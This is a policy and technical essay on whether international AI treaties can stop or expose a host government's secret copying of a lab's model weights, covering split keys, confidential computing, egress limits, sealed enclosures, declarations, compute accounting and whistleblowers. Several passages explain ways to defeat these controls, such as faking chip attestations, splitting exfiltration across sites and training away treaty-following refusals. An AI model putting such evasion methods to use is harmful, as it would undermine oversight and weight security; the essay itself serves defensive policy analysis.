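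Three cases support this view. Britain accepted Huawei under supervision in January 2020 but reversed that decision after the United States imposed new trade restrictions. Congress and two courts treated Chinese control of TikTok as an urgent threat, yet the President let the platform operate for another year while he arranged a sale to investors he approved of. Europe's economy depends heavily on American cloud companies, which gave the European Commission a strong reason to keep finding that American law protected personal data adequately after the Court of Justice had twice disagreed.

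The argument is weaker for Kaspersky than the company suggests. The Justice Department referred the case in August 2021, six months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although Commerce made its decision during the war. The objection that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the FSB was also reasonable, and the company did not contest that obligation. The appeals court in the TikTok case pointed out that a new owner could show the same videos, which is evidence against a plan to suppress them.

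Kaspersky is right that nobody tried its strictest proposal, so its case shows that the US government did not trust real-time review, but not that such a review would have failed. The same is true of the full agreement that TikTok proposed.

Politics probably determined when governments acted and how severely, partly because the inspections left the main question open. If the center in Banbury could have shown that Huawei gave nothing to the Chinese state, ministers could still have removed the company, but they would have needed a different justification. An AI lab's foreign rivals would also have commercial motives for restricting its products, and might use as a pretext the fact that no one can prove a government has no copy of the weights.

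### Why weights are harder than user data

User data keeps flowing. People post new videos and visit new places every day, so an intelligence service that wants current information has to keep collecting it. A monitor gets many chances to notice. If it had a 2 percent chance of detecting the transfer on any given day, and the days were independent, the chance of detecting it within a year would be

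1 − 0.98³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.999.

The same monitor would have a 2 percent chance of detecting someone who copied a lab's weights on a single day. The difference is smaller in practice, because a state that has found a way around the monitor can use it every day undetected. A state that wants each new model also has to copy weights repeatedly, though perhaps only a few times a year.

Governments can also stop a continuing flow of data when they lose trust in a company. The ban on Kaspersky ended its access to American computers, and the Irish order would have ended the transfers to China. Both measures would have been useful even if the foreign government had already collected some data, since old data about people gradually loses value. Weights also become outdated, but a government that has copied them can keep using that model for as long as it likes, even after a ban on further access.

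The Irish courts let TikTok's data transfers continue during the appeal because a few more months of access seemed tolerable. Copying a model's weights could take only minutes, so a court that allowed access to them during an appeal might make its own final judgment pointless.

The governments in these cases also had a simpler option than a treaty verifier has, because when in doubt they could refuse to admit a foreign product or to let their residents' data leave. A verifier that doubts a foreign lab has no product or data transfer to block, because the lab, its weights and its government are all in the other country. It can only withdraw from the agreement or retaliate.

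Model weights are easier to inspect in one respect, because a finished model is a fixed file that the lab can keep on a few machines, with a limited number of ways to copy it off them. Oracle would have had to review a huge body of code that ByteDance's engineers kept changing, and Huawei's inspectors had to understand whole families of equipment. An inspector may be able to help control who can copy the weights from now on, even if they cannot establish what happened to them last year.

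## Can technical safeguards keep weights from the host government?

If a lab can hand over its weights, its government can press it to do so. Engineers could try to build a system that leaves everyone in the host country unable to produce a usable copy. Parts of such a system exist, but their designers mostly had thieves, disloyal employees and cloud companies in mind. A host government can give orders to the people who run the system and send officers to the building where the machines are.

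A safeguard that a government can defeat may still be useful if the government cannot do so secretly, because other states would learn of the access and could respond.

### Splitting the key

A lab normally encrypts its stored weights, so anyone who takes the file also needs the key to use it. If one employee holds the key, the government can order that employee to hand it over. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting the key into shares, so that a set number of holders must combine their shares to reconstruct it.

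Suppose the key is the number 7, and the lab wants any two of three people to be able to recover it. The lab picks a random number, say 3, and uses the formula

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11),

where "modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three holders receive the results for x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The first two holders can recover the key from their shares, 10 and 2. The formula adds the same amount at each step, here 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. Subtracting that amount from the first share gives the key, f(0) = 10 − 3 = 7.

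A single share reveals nothing about the key. The first holder knows that f(1) = 10, but every possible key from 0 to 10 fits that. The key is 0 if the random number was 10, 1 if it was 9, and so on. Real keys have more than 70 digits, so nobody can find one by trying them all.

Where the holders live matters when any two of three shares can unlock the file. If two holders are in the United States, an American court can order both to give up their shares. If only one is, the two foreign holders could unlock the file without the lab if they ever obtained it, and the US government would probably object. One solution is to make four shares, require three to unlock the file, and give two to each country. Neither country can then open the file alone, and the file can still be opened if one share is lost.

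However, a computer normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model, so a lab that serves customers all day always has readable weights in its machines. An agency could order the lab's engineers to copy the weights from a running machine instead of from the encrypted file. It could also order the lab not to split the key to its next model or, as a British technical capability notice might, to keep a way to access the weights. Whoever created the key may also have kept a copy.

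Split keys are therefore best suited to models that nobody is running. The Shanghai lab that decided not to release its hacking model could encrypt the weights this way, and the state security bureau would then need a key share held abroad to decrypt them. This would work only if the lab encrypted the weights before the bureau asked for them and kept no unencrypted copy.

### Protecting weights in use

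Confidential computing is a set of chip features that encrypt data in use and shield it from the machine's operator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version covers a whole AI server. The main processor and the AI chips form a protected area, and the machine's operating system never has the keys to it. The chips also encrypt the links between them, so the weights stay protected as they move from one chip to another.

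A foreign key holder can use this to release the key only to a machine that runs approved software:

1. The chip maker puts a private key in each chip and signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its private key. This signed statement is the attestation.
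4. The key holder checks both signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software that both countries have approved.
5. If everything matches, the key holder sends the key, or a share of it, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

This reduces the main weakness of split keys, because the machine decrypts the weights only where the lab's engineers cannot read them. If the approved software has no function for exporting weights, the engineers cannot simply obey an order to copy them. However, *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a similar system from the chip maker AMD, points out that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. Foreign reviewers would have to read the software and every update to check that it has no export function, much as British engineers reviewed Huawei's code.

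### If the chip maker has the same government

The key holder relies on the chip maker's signature, and so has to trust the maker. Nvidia and AMD are both American companies, so an American lab's government also has authority over the companies that vouch for its chips. It might order a maker to do one of three things:

- certify a false chip key, so that an ordinary computer could pass for a protected one and receive the key to the weights
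- sign altered firmware (the chip's built-in software) that lets an agency read the protected area
- hand over any chip keys that it kept after manufacture

It is unclear whether American law allows the government to order a company to sign a false attestation certificate. The closest precedent is a California case from February 2016, in which a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply specially signed software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI withdrew its request after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on the order. In a separate drug case, a New York judge refused to order Apple to help unlock a phone. If a company did sign a false certificate, a key holder abroad could not detect it from the attestation alone, because the signatures would be valid.

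Inspectors could make this deception harder by recording each chip's public key when the lab installs it and accepting attestations only from those chips. Altered firmware or a weakness in the chip's design would be harder to deal with. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for verification that relies on features built into chips. They suggest scanning finished chips and comparing the layout with the published design, but list this as an open research problem. They also warn that states may have to replace insecure chips.

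The problem is smaller if the lab and the chip maker are in different countries. Beijing would find it hard to make Nvidia sign a false certificate for a Chinese lab's machines, although it might worry that Washington could. CNAS recommends confidential computing to reassure foreign governments that fear American access to their data. At least two American cloud companies already offer it in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. CNAS notes that it costs more than ordinary cloud computing and is too expensive for some markets. Confidential computing would protect a Brazilian ministry's data in Brazil from the US government much better than it would protect a Californian lab's weights in California, because American officers cannot easily enter a building in Brazil.

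### Physical attacks on protected chips

In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from a processor's protected areas. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that an attacker needs direct access to the machine, and that fixing the underlying weakness requires changing the processor's hardware. A software update therefore cannot fully repair existing machines.

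*TEE Anchor* adds that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist such attacks better. This is true of attacks by outsiders, but guards will normally admit officers with a lawful order, and the officers can bring specialists.

Designers of confidential computing usually state openly that they do not try to stop physical attacks by whoever hosts the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes that the host will not physically attack the chips. In the cloud, the host is usually the same company whose software the design treats as untrusted. The assumption may be reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it is much less reasonable if a government can order the company to cooperate. *PAL\*M* (2026), a method for proving facts about large models, likewise assumes that Nvidia's hardware is trustworthy and excludes physical attacks.

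Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. MIRI, the research institute that published their work, says in a shorter *Summary* that current chips are not designed to stop such an attacker from extracting a chip's private key. Scher and Thiergart worry that the attacker could then fake the chip's location. An agency could similarly use an extracted attestation key to fake statements about software, so the verifier would continue to receive valid attestations after the weights had been taken.

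### Limits on outgoing data

A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights, as RAND recommends. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of demanding security requirements for labs, calls for hardware that enforces the limit, so that it holds even if other defenses fail and nobody notices the theft. At 1 megabyte per second, a 1-terabyte file takes about 11.6 days to leave. A thief could halve that time by storing each weight in half a byte instead of one, though this would make the model slightly worse.

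The standard acknowledges that the limit makes sense only if the model's normal output is much smaller than the model. Text takes up so little space that, if a token (a word or part of one) is about four bytes, 1 megabyte per second is enough for 250,000 tokens per second, or 5,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A popular chatbot needs far more than that, so the lab would have to run copies of the model at many sites, each with its own limit. But a thief who controlled ten of these sites could take a different tenth of the model from each and have all of it in 28 hours.

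*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests a way to tighten the limit. Text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a lab could allow less data out without inconveniencing its users. The most capable model could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside, which would write the full reply. If this let the lab cut the limit to 100 kilobytes per second, sending out the terabyte would take 116 days.

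An attacker could still hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses this problem, assuming that the attacker fully controls the server that runs the model. The defender benefits because the weights are large and the model's calculations and output are largely predictable. But the paper explicitly assumes that nobody steals the device holding the model.

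A limit on how much data can leave through the network cable does not keep weights from a host government, because its officers can carry out the drives or whole servers. The government can also order the lab to remove the limit. To prevent that, someone outside the government's authority would need partial control of the equipment.

### Sealed enclosures

The lab could put its machines in a locked enclosure, connected to the outside by a single cable with a device that limits the data rate. Experts from both countries would inspect everything before closing the door. Each country would then add its own seals and cameras, and any authorized opening would require both countries.

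Scher and Thiergart describe a suitable building block, a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The outside connection can carry text but is too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run across several sites. If the chips were Nvidia H100s, the group could hold eight copies of a one-terabyte model.

An enclosure can be designed to prevent seizure or to make it visible. To prevent seizure, it has to detect a break-in and erase the keys or destroy the chips before anyone can read the weights. Scher and Thiergart discuss a proposal for enclosures that destroy a chip in this way, and think one version of the wider system could be designed and tested in under two years. But a government could practice breaking into identical enclosures for months. It might also refuse to allow equipment that could wreck its leading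 lab's machines after a false alarm.

Making seizure visible is easier than preventing it. A seal can be weak as long as it shows that someone has broken it. The enclosure can also send a signed message to the other country every minute, so if officers cut the cable, the missing messages raise the alarm. MIRI thinks inspectors could examine chips for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology, if the host let them in. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the automated parts. They list tamper-proof enclosures and monitoring devices among the things engineers still have to develop or identify, and they expect states to be able to get around such systems until there is much more research.

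A power cut can also stop the messages, and a host might stage one to gain time. An agreement would therefore need deadlines. For example, it could give inspectors the right to examine the seals within 24 hours of any interruption. If the host refused them entry, the refusal would be public and other states could respond to it, even though it would not prove that the host had taken the weights.

A government that broke the seals openly might still get the weights, and other states could not take them back. The risk of being seen will deter a government that values the agreement, but not one that expects a war soon.

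### Keeping part of the model abroad

A lab could keep part of its model in another country. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own weights. If the lab kept the first half of the layers in San Francisco and the second half in London, American officers could seize only the first half. That half would not run by itself, although having it might reduce the cost of training a replacement for the rest.

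The distance would slow the model down. London is about 8,600 kilometers from San Francisco, and light in a fiber cable travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a round trip takes at least 86 milliseconds. The model normally has to finish one token before it starts the next, so each conversation could produce at most about 12 tokens per second, even if the computing took no time. A 10,000-token answer would take over 14 minutes, compared with a little over 3 minutes at 50 tokens per second. Someone reading a chatbot's replies might not mind, but a company using the model for long programming tasks would.

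Foreign custody also gives the foreign government power over the lab. Britain could stop the service by switching off its half, and British agencies could use a hacking warrant to access that half. Britain and the United States are close allies, so a Chinese verifier might suspect them of combining the halves. The verifier would trust the arrangement more if the second half were in a country unlikely to help Washington, but the US government would be least willing to allow that.

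### Computing on encrypted weights

If machines could run a model without ever decrypting its weights, seizing the machines would be of little use. This is possible in principle, as the three shares from the earlier example show. Suppose 7 is now one of the model's weights, and the model has to multiply it by 2. Each holder doubles their own share, modulo 11, so 10, 2 and 5 become 9, 4 and 10. The step between the first two results is 4 − 9 = −5, which equals 6 modulo 11, and subtracting it from the first result gives 9 − 6 = 3. This matches 2 × 7 = 14, which also equals 3 modulo 11. The holders have doubled the weight without any of them learning what it is.

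A real model also needs more complicated operations, which require the holders to exchange many messages and make the method very slow. PUMA, a system published in 2023, divides the work among three servers in this way. It took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 100-token reply would take more than eight hours. Newer methods are faster, but computing on encrypted weights is still far too slow for a leading lab's normal business.

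A related method, homomorphic encryption, lets a single machine calculate with encrypted numbers. It is also slow, and someone still needs a key to read the answers. If that key also decrypts the weights, the government only has to find whoever holds it, so the lab would have to split the key or keep it abroad too.

### The host can forbid foreign custody

A lab cannot place its weights abroad if its government bans the export. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The technologies would join a catalog with two lists. According to CSET's description of the 2025 edition, companies may not export technologies on the first list under any circumstances and face restrictions on exporting those on the second.

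China's draft export controls would prohibit exporting the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. A lab could then not legally send such a model to a foreign custodian. The draft would also prohibit exporting AI systems that generate malicious code, and it would restrict exports of tools that help find software flaws.

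For restricted models, it matters whether the technology itself leaves China. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson on how the rules would apply:

| What a Chinese lab does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners query it through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
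| Runs it on the lab's own cloud abroad | An export, but can qualify for an automatic license |
| Installs it locally abroad in other cases | An export that needs a license |
| Publishes the weights | Can qualify for an automatic license |

Foreign custody appears to belong in the third row, because it works only if the lab does not control the foreign machines. The draft is therefore most lenient where the lab keeps control of the weights or releases them publicly. A share of a key is harder to classify because it is a random number and contains no AI technology. A cautious lab would probably ask the ministry before sending a share abroad.

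Until the final catalog takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. *对拟增列的技术实施出口前登记管理的主要考虑和具体要求是什么？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, says the requirement covers transfers of ownership, licenses for use abroad, and cases in which a foreign entity takes control of the technology's owner. Simple storage with a foreign custodian may not fit any of these categories, but the ministry can add others.

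China could make an exception for an international agreement. The ministry has already promised easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It also plans to remove outdated technologies from the catalog, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Without an exception, a lab might get permission to place a model abroad only once the model was no longer worth protecting. The United States can also block such transfers, as its export-control order against Anthropic's models showed in June 2026.

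### Which designs make secret access visible?

| Design | How the host could still get the weights | Would another state notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Split keys for stored weights | Copy them from a running machine | Only if the host asks for a foreign share |
| Confidential computing | Attack the chips or get help from their maker | Probably not |
| Limit on outgoing data | Seize the hardware or remove the limit | Only if it helps monitor the site |
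| Sealed, jointly monitored enclosure | Break in | Yes, unless the host can deceive the seals and cameras |
| Part of the model or key abroad | Get the custodian's help, or steal the missing part | The custodian would know of a request, but might miss a theft |

The designs work better together. A sealed enclosure would make it harder to attack the chips unnoticed, and confidential computing would make it harder for the lab's engineers to copy the weights without opening the enclosure. The host would then have to break in, ask a foreigner for help or find a flaw in the system. A verifier would have a fair chance of noticing a break-in or a request, but not a flaw that only the host knew about.

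None of these designs can reveal what happened before it was installed. If an agency copied a model in March and engineers sealed the machines in June, the seals would be intact, the attestations valid and the outgoing traffic normal. OpenAI's o3 model is a real example, since securing the company's own copies today would not affect the one at Los Alamos.

A lab can protect a later model's weights from the start, but only if the safeguards cover its training. Covering training is difficult because labs save many intermediate copies that their engineers need to examine. Training also uses thousands of chips with fast connections, which are much harder to seal than a group of 128. If the lab builds the new model by training an old one further, an agency with the old weights already has the starting point. Until a lab has trained a new model under such safeguards, a verifier has to assume that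 the host government may already have a copy of the lab's best model.

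## Can an agreement work if host-government access cannot be ruled out?

A verifier may still want an agreement even if it cannot rule out that a lab's own government has the model weights. The drafters could require the government to declare its copies, allow checks on how it uses AI chips, change its secrecy laws or protect people who report it. They could also assume that every government has its labs' models and set limits that would still make sense if so. What each approach achieves depends on whether the state has promised to keep weights from third parties, to keep them within the lab, or to limit its own use of AI.

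### What draft treaties say about weights

Proposals for AI treaties mostly deal with training and chips, and treat weight security as a supporting measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring audits of the most heavily trained models and of their developers' information security. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post introducing the proposal, adds that the treaty would ideally cover public and private models, whether for civilian or military use.

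A security audit shows how well a lab can keep intruders out. A lab that gave its government a copy of its model under a valid order could still pass, because nobody broke in. Most AI safety institutes are government bodies, so if the host's own institute did the audit, it would be checking on its own government.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023 draft) would require each state to prohibit the development and use of dangerous AI systems, as well as their civilian or military possession. A government copy of a banned model would violate that rule, but so would the lab's own copy. The ban would not stop a government from obtaining copies of models that labs may lawfully keep, which are the ones it would normally ask for.

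The Council of Europe's AI convention is the first treaty on AI, according to R Street's *Five promising cybersecurity measures from the first ever international AI treaty*. Article 12 encourages states to promote the reliability and security of AI systems. But under Article 3, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and most governments would describe taking a copy of a leading model as such an activity.

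To protect labs' secrets, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets staff of its technical body examine training data only under supervision, with each access logged. But it also requires that body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Read literally, this requirement could cover the saved copies of models that the body is allowed to demand. Each government would then get the weights of models from the other's labs through the treaty itself, though only for models trained within the treaty's limits.

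Research on verification has much the same focus. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite images to whistleblowers, for detecting unauthorized training and data centers rather than the copying of an existing model. But Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to be able to monitor every running copy of a model, which requires the weights to stay where they are, so they suggest keeping them inside one closely watched data center. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly describes custody enforced by hardware as a possible basis for verifiable commitments about access. Both ideas need safeguards that can withstand the host government, which current hardware probably cannot do.

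### Declaring the government's copies

An agreement could treat the host government like any other holder of model weights. The government would declare which models its agencies have, where they keep them and when they received them. The first American declaration would include OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. Like the lab, the government would also have to meet a security standard, log who uses the weights, report any further copies and admit inspectors.

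States have declared more sensitive things. Scher and colleagues note that the 1991 START I treaty included a classified agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their declared strategic weapons. Scher and colleagues' own draft requires each state to update a register of AI chip clusters at least every 90 days.

A register of model copies could list a fingerprint for each file, like the one that attestation uses for software. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Without seeing the weights, an inspector could have the fingerprint recalculated on site and confirm that the file is the declared one.

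Declaring copies gives agencies a lawful way to hold a model. A laboratory that only wants to study aging plutonium would have little reason to hide its copy, and the verifier could check how well the laboratory guards it. Declarations also remove the argument over what counts as "authorized" access. If an agency has an undeclared copy, the state has broken the agreement, even if domestic law allows the copy.

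However, an agency can declare one copy and hide another. An inspector can use a fingerprint to identify a file they have been shown, but not to find a hidden one. A declared copy could even provide cover, because officials who noticed that an agency was using the model would assume it was using the declared copy. An honest state would also reveal more than a dishonest one, since foreign spies could use its list to decide where to look.

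Agencies would resist inspections too, so the draft treaty allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Militaries might not accept the treaty without this concession, but it would apply to the buildings where a government is most likely to keep its copies.

Even a false declaration has some value to the other side. If a defector later produces evidence of an undeclared copy, the host cannot claim that it understood the treaty differently, because it signed a list that left the copy out.

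### Checking use instead of possession

A verifier could instead leave the weights alone and check what states do with their chips. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Owners declare their large chip clusters, and users declare the jobs they run on them.
2. The verifier repeats parts of some declared jobs on computers that both sides trust, to check that the declarations are true.
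3. It estimates how much the chips could have done in total, for example from meters that show how long they were running.
4. It subtracts the declared jobs. A large remainder suggests undeclared use.
5. It looks for hidden clusters, for instance by tracking chips from the factory.

Sampling makes the second step fairly effective. If 1 percent of the declared jobs were false and the verifier checked 300 at random, it would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing all the false ones.

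The subtraction is less precise. Suppose a data center runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, which makes 7.2 million chip-hours. An H100 can do up to 989 trillion operations per second, or 3.56 × 10¹⁸ per hour. In practice chips fall well short of their peak speed. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about 50 percent of it, or 1.78 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour. If the lab declares jobs that add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, they account for

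1.2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.78 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 6.74 million chip-hours.

That leaves 0.46 million chip-hours, or about 6 percent, unexplained. A secret project could have used them by running 640 chips all month. But if the lab's jobs ran at just under 47 percent of peak speed instead of 50, there would be no remainder.

Errors of this size matter less for the projects Baker and colleagues focus on, which use thousands of chips for several months, but a government team with a copied model needs far less computing power.

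A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits into the memory of 16 H100s. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 trillion in all. According to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s have a combined peak speed of 15,824 trillion operations per second. Baker and colleagues say that chips achieve anything from under 1 percent of their peak to about 90 percent, depending on the work. Even at 1 percent, the 16 chips would produce

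0.01 × 15,824 ÷ 2 ≈ 79 tokens per second,

or nearly 7 million a day. That is plenty for a small team of analysts or hackers.

| | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project at the lower end of Baker and colleagues' scope | 2,000 | 90 days | 4.3 million |
| A government team running a copied model | 16 | 1 year | 140,000 |

The team would need about 31 years to use as much computing as the larger project. If it hid its work in the data center from the example above, it would use 0.16 percent of the chips, far less than the 6 percent the verifier could not explain. It might not need to hide, because the draft treaty lets groups of up to 16 H100s stay outside declared facilities.

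The team could also adapt the model. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to do 10²² training operations, the level above which their draft requires a report. So a state could retrain a copied model on those chips for a week without having to report it. The same chips would take 73 days to reach 10²³ operations, the draft's limit for further training of existing models.

Baker and colleagues expect sensors and staff interviews to miss deployments this small, and think that only monitoring built into the chips or their network connections might catch them. But an agency that wanted to break the rules would use chips without such monitoring.

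Whether this defeats the approach depends on what the state has promised not to do. Training a successor to the model or reading an entire population's messages takes many chips for a long time. Planning a single act of sabotage does not, so chip accounting is unlikely to reveal it.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that states use AI agents built to follow instructions except where this would breach a designated treaty, so even a small deployment would refuse forbidden work. This might restrain a government that queries a model on the lab's servers. But as MIRI points out, no known defense stops a determined attacker with the weights from getting around such limits. A government with its own copy of the weights could try to train the refusals away.

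### Changing the host's law

Chip accounting cannot detect the copying of model weights, but the people who receive the government's demand know about it. An agreement could require each state to ban secret orders for weights at monitored sites, to notify the verifier of every demand, and to exempt reports under the agreement from nondisclosure rules.

States do change their laws to carry out treaties. Scher and colleagues cite the act Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention and the changes it made to the Clean Air Act after the Montreal Protocol. Their draft agreement cancels any contract that would stop someone from reporting a violation. But a lab's duty to keep quiet about a government demand normally comes from a statute or an official order, not a contract. The draft partly covers this by forbidding states to prosecute whistleblowers. A treaty meant to reveal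 host access would also need an express provision that nondisclosure orders do not bind a company when it answers the verifier.

Notifying the verifier could interfere with genuine investigations. If the FBI copied weights from the laptop of an engineer suspected of stealing them for China, notifying Beijing immediately would warn the government he was suspected of working for. The United States would insist on an exception for spying cases, but these are among the few cases in which surveillance law could give agents an American lab's weights. A better compromise would be to delay the notice, or to have a neutral body keep it sealed until the case ends. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could not hold sealed notices, because it has to pass on everything it receives.

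A government could also secretly exempt itself from the new law while the verifier went on reading the public text. It could adopt a classified interpretation, as the United States did for telephone records, or ignore the law, as President Bush did with warrantless wiretapping.

A treaty cannot stop a government from secretly demanding a lab's model weights, but the law can make it harder to find people who will comply. For example, it could make an order for weights invalid unless the verifier has confirmed in writing that it was notified, and make it a crime to obey an order without that confirmation. A lab's lawyers could then cite a public statute if officials asked them to trust a secret memorandum.

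The threat of punishment might not be fully convincing. In 2008 Congress gave retroactive immunity from lawsuits to the telephone companies that had helped with the wiretapping, so a cooperative lab might expect similar treatment. In China, where no independent court could hold an agency to the new law, lawyers would have even less reason to rely on it. A ban on secret orders would therefore probably restrain Washington more than Beijing, and American negotiators would notice the imbalance.

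If the law bans access only at monitored sites, a government agency could obey it and still ask for a backup of the weights kept in another building. The ban would have to apply to the weights wherever they are.

### Protecting and interviewing staff

Legal exemptions help only if someone comes forward. It makes sense to encourage people to do so, because insiders or leaked documents exposed all five of the best-known secret arrangements between companies and intelligence services, and because it needs no new technology.

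The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith. States may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and must offer asylum to them and their families. Financial rewards might also encourage people to report. Wasil and colleagues cite the US financial regulator's program, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million for reporting that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds.

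A host determined to hide something can monitor lab employees' phones and computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that staff regularly visit a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the host could not tell who had talked. The verifier could show each employee the parts of the lab's declarations that concern their work and ask whether anything was wrong. This might expose a handover that the employee did not know about. For example, an engineer might remember a large transfer that was missing from the declared log.

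Much of this protection depends on the government the employee would be accusing. A state that has secretly taken weights in breach of a treaty may also ignore the treaty's ban on prosecuting witnesses. Asylum helps people who can leave, but the host controls the border and may detain relatives who stay behind. Some proposals also leave the host in a strong position. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. The 2023 draft defines a whistleblower as someone who reports either to a trusted international agency or to the state where the wrongdoing takes place, but only the agency is useful when that state is the wrongdoer.

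The number of people who know is a further limit. By Baker and colleagues' count, Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models. Suppose a verifier interviews one in ten of them at random. If 20 of them know about a government copy, the chance that the verifier meets at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If only three people know, it falls to 0.27, and the person may still say nothing. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and small teams as the obvious ways to evade whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect labs to need fewer people as AI takes over more of their engineering work.

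Whistleblower rewards are harder to use for reports about model weights than for reports of fraud. To discourage false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the report. Confirming that an agency has a copy of the weights may require a document, and an employee who takes a classified document risks a much longer prison sentence than one who only talks.

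The protection also covers only violations and certain extreme dangers. If the agreement allows government copies, an employee who reveals one is probably just leaking a secret. A state that wants insiders to report host access first has to make that access a violation.

These reasons do not all apply equally in every country. In the United States, an employee can hire a lawyer, approach a senator or talk to a newspaper, and formal protection would add to those options. In China, the treaty office might be the only safe place to talk, so employees would need it more, but using it would also be riskier. Interviews can still put pressure on a host that tries to manipulate them. If the host kept the lab's system administrators away from the verifier's office, for example, their colleagues could tell the verifier who was missing.

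### Assuming that both governments have the weights

The drafters could also assume that each government has a copy of every lab's best model on its territory, instead of trying to prove that it doesn't. They would then set limits that both sides could accept on that assumption, and apply them to things that are easier to check, such as the number of chips or the scale of training. A secret handover would matter much less, because the other side would already have allowed for it.

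Scher and Thiergart expect governments to play a major role in AI development and consider well-resourced states the most likely to cheat, so they draw little distinction between a lab and its host government.

The assumption is harder to accept because the two sides' labs are not equally good. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. By either figure, the US government would have the better model on the day of signing.

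An immediate freeze would preserve that advantage. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is close to a freeze. It lets states keep using existing models, but its training limit is too low to rebuild many of them. China could not train a model as good as the best American one, so a lead that might have lasted seven months would last as long as the treaty. If Beijing assumes that American intelligence already has the best American model, it has little reason to agree.

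An agreement could instead set the limit at the level the American labs have reached, so that Chinese labs could catch up before they had to stop. Beijing would find this fairer, but Washington would probably give up its lead only if it thought the next generation of models was dangerous in anyone's hands, or that the lead would not last anyway. Finke similarly argues that states' incentives depend heavily on the size of the gap, and that a stronger belief in large-scale risks would make them more willing to accept limits on their sovereignty.

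Even then, equal limits on training might not produce equal models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If the American lead consisted entirely of seven months' better methods, it would be worth a factor of

3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9.

Chinese labs would need almost twice the computing power to match it. A treaty could give them a higher limit for a while, but the US Senate seems very unlikely to approve that.

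The leader could also share its best model as an online service. Baker and colleagues list a rule requiring this among those a verifier could check, by confirming that the answers come from the promised model. But the provider could read the queries and switch off the service, so an intelligence agency would value it less than having the weights.

A more basic difficulty is that a country can assume a rival government has access to its labs' models without knowing how capable those models are. Labs can keep their best models for internal use, so China might accept that the US government has every American model and still not know how good the best one is. Under this assumption, the parties no longer need to establish who has a copy, but reliable information about the labs' unreleased models becomes more important.

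### Which promises these approaches support

| Approach | Keep weights from third parties | Keep weights within the lab | Limit the state's own use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare government copies | Lets inspectors check how well the state guards them | Needs an exception for declared copies | Shows where to monitor |
| Account for chip use | Hardly helps | Does not help, since storing a file uses no AI chips | Works for large projects |
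| Change secrecy laws | Lets labs report thefts | Helps most, if the host obeys | Lets labs report orders for forbidden work |
| Protect and interview staff | Can reveal poor security | Can reveal a handover if enough people know | Can reveal large forbidden projects |
| Assume access | Still needs this promise, as there are more copies to protect | Gives this promise up | Relies on this promise |

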